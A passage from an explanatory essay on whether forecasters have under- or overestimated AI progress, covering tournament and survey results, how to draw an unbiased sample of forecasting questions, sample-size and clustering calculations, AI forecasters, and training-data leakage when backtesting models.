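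Discussion also affected the two groups differently. On the question of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by 42% during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' roughly tripled. Agreement among superforecasters may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent forecasters, since people who have persuaded each other can share a mistake. Superforecasters still gave a lower chance than experts that Bostrom would affirm it by 2030, at 1% compared with 9%.

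In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. The group with longer timelines scored slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't settle when human-level AI will come. The AI Futures Project noted that it would be naive to conclude, from the respondents being about right on benchmarks, that AI was on track for their median date of 2030. People with later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will come. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how close AI is to human level when it scores high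 on a benchmark. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks.

Three of the AI Futures Project's staff did well in the AI Digest survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They gained most on Cybench, which rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. They did worst on benchmarks where they overestimated progress, SWE-Bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. These results cover only staff who agreed to be named, so they may overstate how well the team did. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was deciding how the questions resolved and how to score them.

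The table sorts the main results from the four sets by whether forecasters expected too little progress or too much. For revenue, public concern and similar figures, "too little" means the real number was higher than the forecast.

| Set | Expected too little | About right | Expected too much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus tournament | Benchmark scores | Economic figures | Computing power, numbers of papers |
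| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | MATH, MMLU and the olympiad; QuALITY (superforecasters) | QuALITY (experts) | Cheap hydrogen, direct air capture |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue, OpenAI's risk ratings | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-Bench Verified, public concern |
| *AI 2027*, as graded in February 2026 | OpenAI's revenue, slightly | Most growth in computing power; time horizons, by the corrected curve | SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI's value, AI's contribution to AI research |

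## How an unbiased sample of forecasts would be drawn

The questions in these sets were chosen for particular purposes, and a different choice might have changed the result. Todd mostly reviewed numerical forecasts and found that they predicted progress that was too slow, while the AI Forecast Ledger collects bold public claims, and most of those it has settled did not come true. A random sample of forecasts would be fairer, but drawing one requires first defining the population to sample from.

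### What the sample should represent

The easiest source is the archive of AI questions on forecasting websites. A random sample of these would show how well forecasters do on the questions people ask. It would be weaker evidence about AI progress in general, because the archives overrepresent checkable tasks. Writing clear definitions of anything vaguer takes a lot of work, which *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives as a reason why AI is a poor fit for forecasting.

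A sample of all capabilities would match the early-arrival claim better, but nobody has a list of them or a rule for counting them. Programming, for example, could count as one capability or as a separate one for each language. Work tasks are easier to list because governments publish catalogues of occupations and their tasks, and a researcher can weight each task by the hours people spend on it. But a sample drawn this way would contain almost no research mathematics, where AI has beaten some forecasts by decades.

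The choice can reverse the verdict. In this invented example, forecasters have answered 100 questions:

| Kind of task | Questions | AI beat the median forecast | Share of working hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming and mathematics | 60 | 42 (70%) | 10% |
| Office work | 20 | 8 (40%) | 50% |
| Physical work | 20 | 7 (35%) | 40% |

If every question counts equally, AI beat the forecast 57% of the time, and forecasters look too slow. Weighting by working hours gives

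(0.10 × 70%) + (0.50 × 40%) + (0.40 × 35%) = 41%

and the same forecasters look too fast. More data wouldn't settle the matter. With ten times as many independent questions in the same proportions, both figures would be more than four standard errors from 50%, in opposite directions. (A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.)

Giving each kind of task equal weight produces an average of 48%, but that figure depends on how the kinds are defined. If programming and mathematics are listed as two kinds instead of one, each with a rate of 70%, the average rises to 54%. Weighting by working hours is also a judgment, since weighting by wages would count programming for more. Counting every question equally leaves the weights to whoever wrote the questions. The best a researcher can do is choose the weights before seeing any outcomes, and publish the result for each kind of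 task so that readers can apply their own weights.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters, shows how much such choices matter. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the other half are computer-generated from databases. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the overall score weights the two halves equally. Superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved database questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each database question. Their published score on market questions also fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of questions had become harder.

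### A workable design

A research group that wants to test forecasts about AI for the end of 2028 should list the candidate questions, with rules for resolving them, before anyone knows the answers. Writing questions afterwards from news or published results introduces a selection effect even if each question is fair. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so people who take their questions from later news tend to leave the company out.

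*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 17,429 questions about scientific advances. When the models had to date an advance, their guesses were on average between 5 and 36 months too late. But the date questions covered only advances that had appeared by March 2026. The training data of one model, GPT-5.4, ended in August 2025, so its guesses for later advances could be at most about seven months too early but years too late. Even an unbiased forecaster would therefore have guessed too late on average.

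Next, the group sorts the candidates by kind of task and draws at random within each kind. If 700 of 1,000 candidates were about benchmarks, a simple random draw of 100 would include about 70 benchmark candidates and perhaps too few about practical work. The group could instead draw 50 of each and apply its chosen weights in the analysis.

All the forecasters should see the same background figures and answer in the same week, because a new model can appear partway through a longer survey, as o3 did during the AI Digest survey for 2025. The group should recruit the forecasters before it sees any answers and assign them questions at random, because people who choose their own questions may skip the ones they find hardest. It should also ask for several percentiles, so that it can calculate the percentile at which each outcome fell as well as count how often AI beat the median.

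When a question comes due, two judges who haven't seen the forecasts decide it separately, and a third settles any disagreement. A judge who knew that most forecasters had expected failure might treat a borderline success differently. Some questions will still be unclear. If AI beat the median forecast on 55 of 100 questions and missed it on 35, with 10 unclear, the group should report that AI beat the median on 55% to 65% of questions, rather than drop the unclear ones and report 61%.

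Milestones that haven't happened by the end of 2028 stay in the sample, which avoids truncation. The group can compare the number reached by then with the sum of the forecast probabilities, as with the 2016 survey's 32 tasks.

### How many questions it would take

Suppose AI really beats the median forecast 65% of the time, instead of the 50% that fair forecasts would give. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in either direction. The number of independent questions they need is

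n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 85

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A smaller bias takes more questions to detect, about 194 if the true rate is 60%. The 69 resolved questions in the Metaculus tournament would have been too few for either, even if they had been independent.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 AI model versions scored on the same twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Scores on tests of paid work, such as GDPval, correlated with scores on the academic benchmarks.

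Those figures probably overstate the problem for forecasts. About half of the variation in the main shared factor followed the models' release dates, and forecasters can expect newer models to be better. A shared improvement makes their errors correlated only to the extent that they fail to expect it. Tests of AI agents also seem to have less in common. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from agent benchmarks, one component explained 55% of the variation across five broad groups of tests, but only 25% to 34% across individual benchmarks.

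Suppose, then, that the questions come in groups of ten, such as ten benchmarks that the same new models will affect, with a correlation of 0.3 within groups and none between them. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives a standard formula from survey sampling for the design effect, the factor by which the required sample grows:

design effect = 1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

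The 85 questions become about 315. Put the other way, a hundred such questions contain only as much information as 27 independent ones.

More questions in the same groups soon add little information. With a correlation of 0.3, ten groups can never give more information than 10 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 33 independent questions, however many questions each contains. At that correlation, 136 questions in groups of three give as much information as 315 in groups of ten. Clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related test questions, estimate the correlation's effect from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the correlation. But *GYROval* warns that such methods need about 50 groups to be reliable, and 315 questions in groups of ten make only 32.

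Forecasts in separate groups can still be wrong for the same reason. If a new training method speeds up every kind of AI in 2028, forecasts about programming, office work and robots may all prove too low. The sample should therefore cover several years, with a new round of forecasts in each.

Shared measurements cause a similar problem. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that 52 of the 71 measurements of AI progress in a selected record came from METR's work on time horizons. By a standard index, the 71 were as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. If METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work, all 52 measurements may be wrong in the same way.

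### What each view predicts

A sample like this could separate the three views, because they predict different results:

| Result in the sample | Forecasters were too slow | The record has been filtered | AI is ahead mainly on checkable tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI beats the median on checkable tasks | Well over half the time | About half the time | Well over half the time |
| AI beats the median on hard-to-check tasks | Well over half the time | About half the time | Half the time or less |
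| Results above the 90th percentile | More than 10% on both kinds of task | About 10% | More than 10% on checkable tasks only |
| Milestones reached so far | More than expected | About as many as expected | More than expected on checkable tasks only |
| Questions that never make the news | AI is still ahead | AI is behind more often than ahead | AI is ahead if the task is checkable |

For the last row, the group would also need to check, after the questions resolve, which ones journalists and commentators had written about. If AI was early on 80% of those and on 50% of the whole sample, the difference would measure how much publicity distorts the record.

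Hard-to-check tasks provide the main test for distinguishing a general bias from an advantage on checkable tasks. Telling a 65% rate on one kind of task from a 50% rate on the other takes about 170 independent questions of each kind, or about 630 of each if the questions come in correlated groups of ten. Putting both kinds in every group would reduce the number needed, because a general improvement in models would then affect both sides of the comparison.

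No sample can prove that forecasts have no bias. If AI progress beat the median forecast on 52% of 315 questions in groups of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 63%. That would rule out 65% but would be consistent with a moderate bias in either direction.

### Efforts that come close

The AI Futures Project and the AI Digest repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. It closed on 25 January, so all the forecasts were on record about 11 months before the end of the year. But the organisers chose the developments they thought most important to track, and the forecasters were volunteers who could skip any question. Cotra also registered percentiles for 2026 in January, though these are one person's forecasts. The LEAP surveys come closest to using a fixed group of forecasters,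 because they return to a standing panel.

ForecastBench comes closer to random sampling. According to Epoch AI, it regularly samples new rounds of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Each round has 500 questions, more than the 315 in the calculation above. Most concern world events and economic data, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of AI, but a research group could use the same method on a pool of AI questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced plans to add questions that forecasters answer with percentiles.

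### AI forecasters

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), so few people could pay for forecasts on hundreds of questions. AI forecasters are much cheaper and now do about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared people and AI more directly, on the same new questions. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the third quarter of 2024, the gap was 11.3 points.

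These scores may not carry over to newly written questions about AI, because those have no market price to copy. On ForecastBench's market questions, most AI forecasters can see the market price. Dominus found that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is still below the 70.93 they would have got by copying it.

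AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. A good sample would include such questions, for instance whether AI could fold laundry as fast as a shop employee if a leading laboratory spent a year on the problem.

Another difficulty is that the early-arrival claim is mostly about human forecasters, and an AI's errors may differ from theirs. The errors may also be similar, since Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which he calls a "forecasting anomaly". He says that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some of the experts he spoke to doubted that there was any anomaly. A research group could test whether the errors match by giving people and AI the same random subset of questions, and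 use the AI's answers to the remaining questions only if they do.

Generating more forecasts doesn't produce more independent outcomes. An AI could answer 10,000 questions about 2028 in a day, but a single new model might determine the outcomes of hundreds of them.

### Questions the AI may have seen

Researchers could avoid waiting for outcomes by testing AI forecasters on past questions. They could take every question about AI from 2019 to 2025, tell a current model to forecast as if the outcomes were unknown, and compare its answers with what happened. But the model's training data may include those outcomes.

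Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate how much this helps a model. Suppose a leaked memory moves its forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest answer to the truth. Then

reduction in Brier score = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

If a forecast made without any memory of the outcome gave 10% to an event that happened, its Brier score is 0.81. A leaked memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 55%, cuts the score to about 0.20, removing three-quarters of the error. The absolute reduction is largest where the original forecast was most wrong, so leaked memories would do most to hide the surprises that a test for forecast bias is meant to detect.

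Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, doesn't work as a test of whether that data contained the answers, though this is the usual check. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions, as they would if their training data had contained the answers. A model's training data is more informative about the period around its cutoff, so even without the answers, its forecasts get worse the longer after the cutoff a question resolves.

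A better check is whether the model's error jumps suddenly at its training cutoff, since its memory of outcomes stops there, while the usefulness of its general knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with one whose training ended before any of the outcomes were known. The first check assumes that gradual fading and measures leakage only near the cutoff. The second assumes that the two models' forecasts, if made without leakage, would change over time in the same way.

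Telling the model to ignore what it learned later isn't enough. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge what period a piece of their knowledge dates from. Limiting the model's searches to older web pages isn't enough either, because search engines sometimes return later pages despite a date limit.

In questions about AI, a model's name can also leak information about how good the model is. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two named AI systems would score higher on a benchmark. They were right for 77% to 80% of pairs. They did less well on systems released after their training cutoff, but still better than ranking the systems by release date. A past question about a named model's score may therefore be easier for a current AI than it was for forecasters at the time,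 even if the AI never saw the score.
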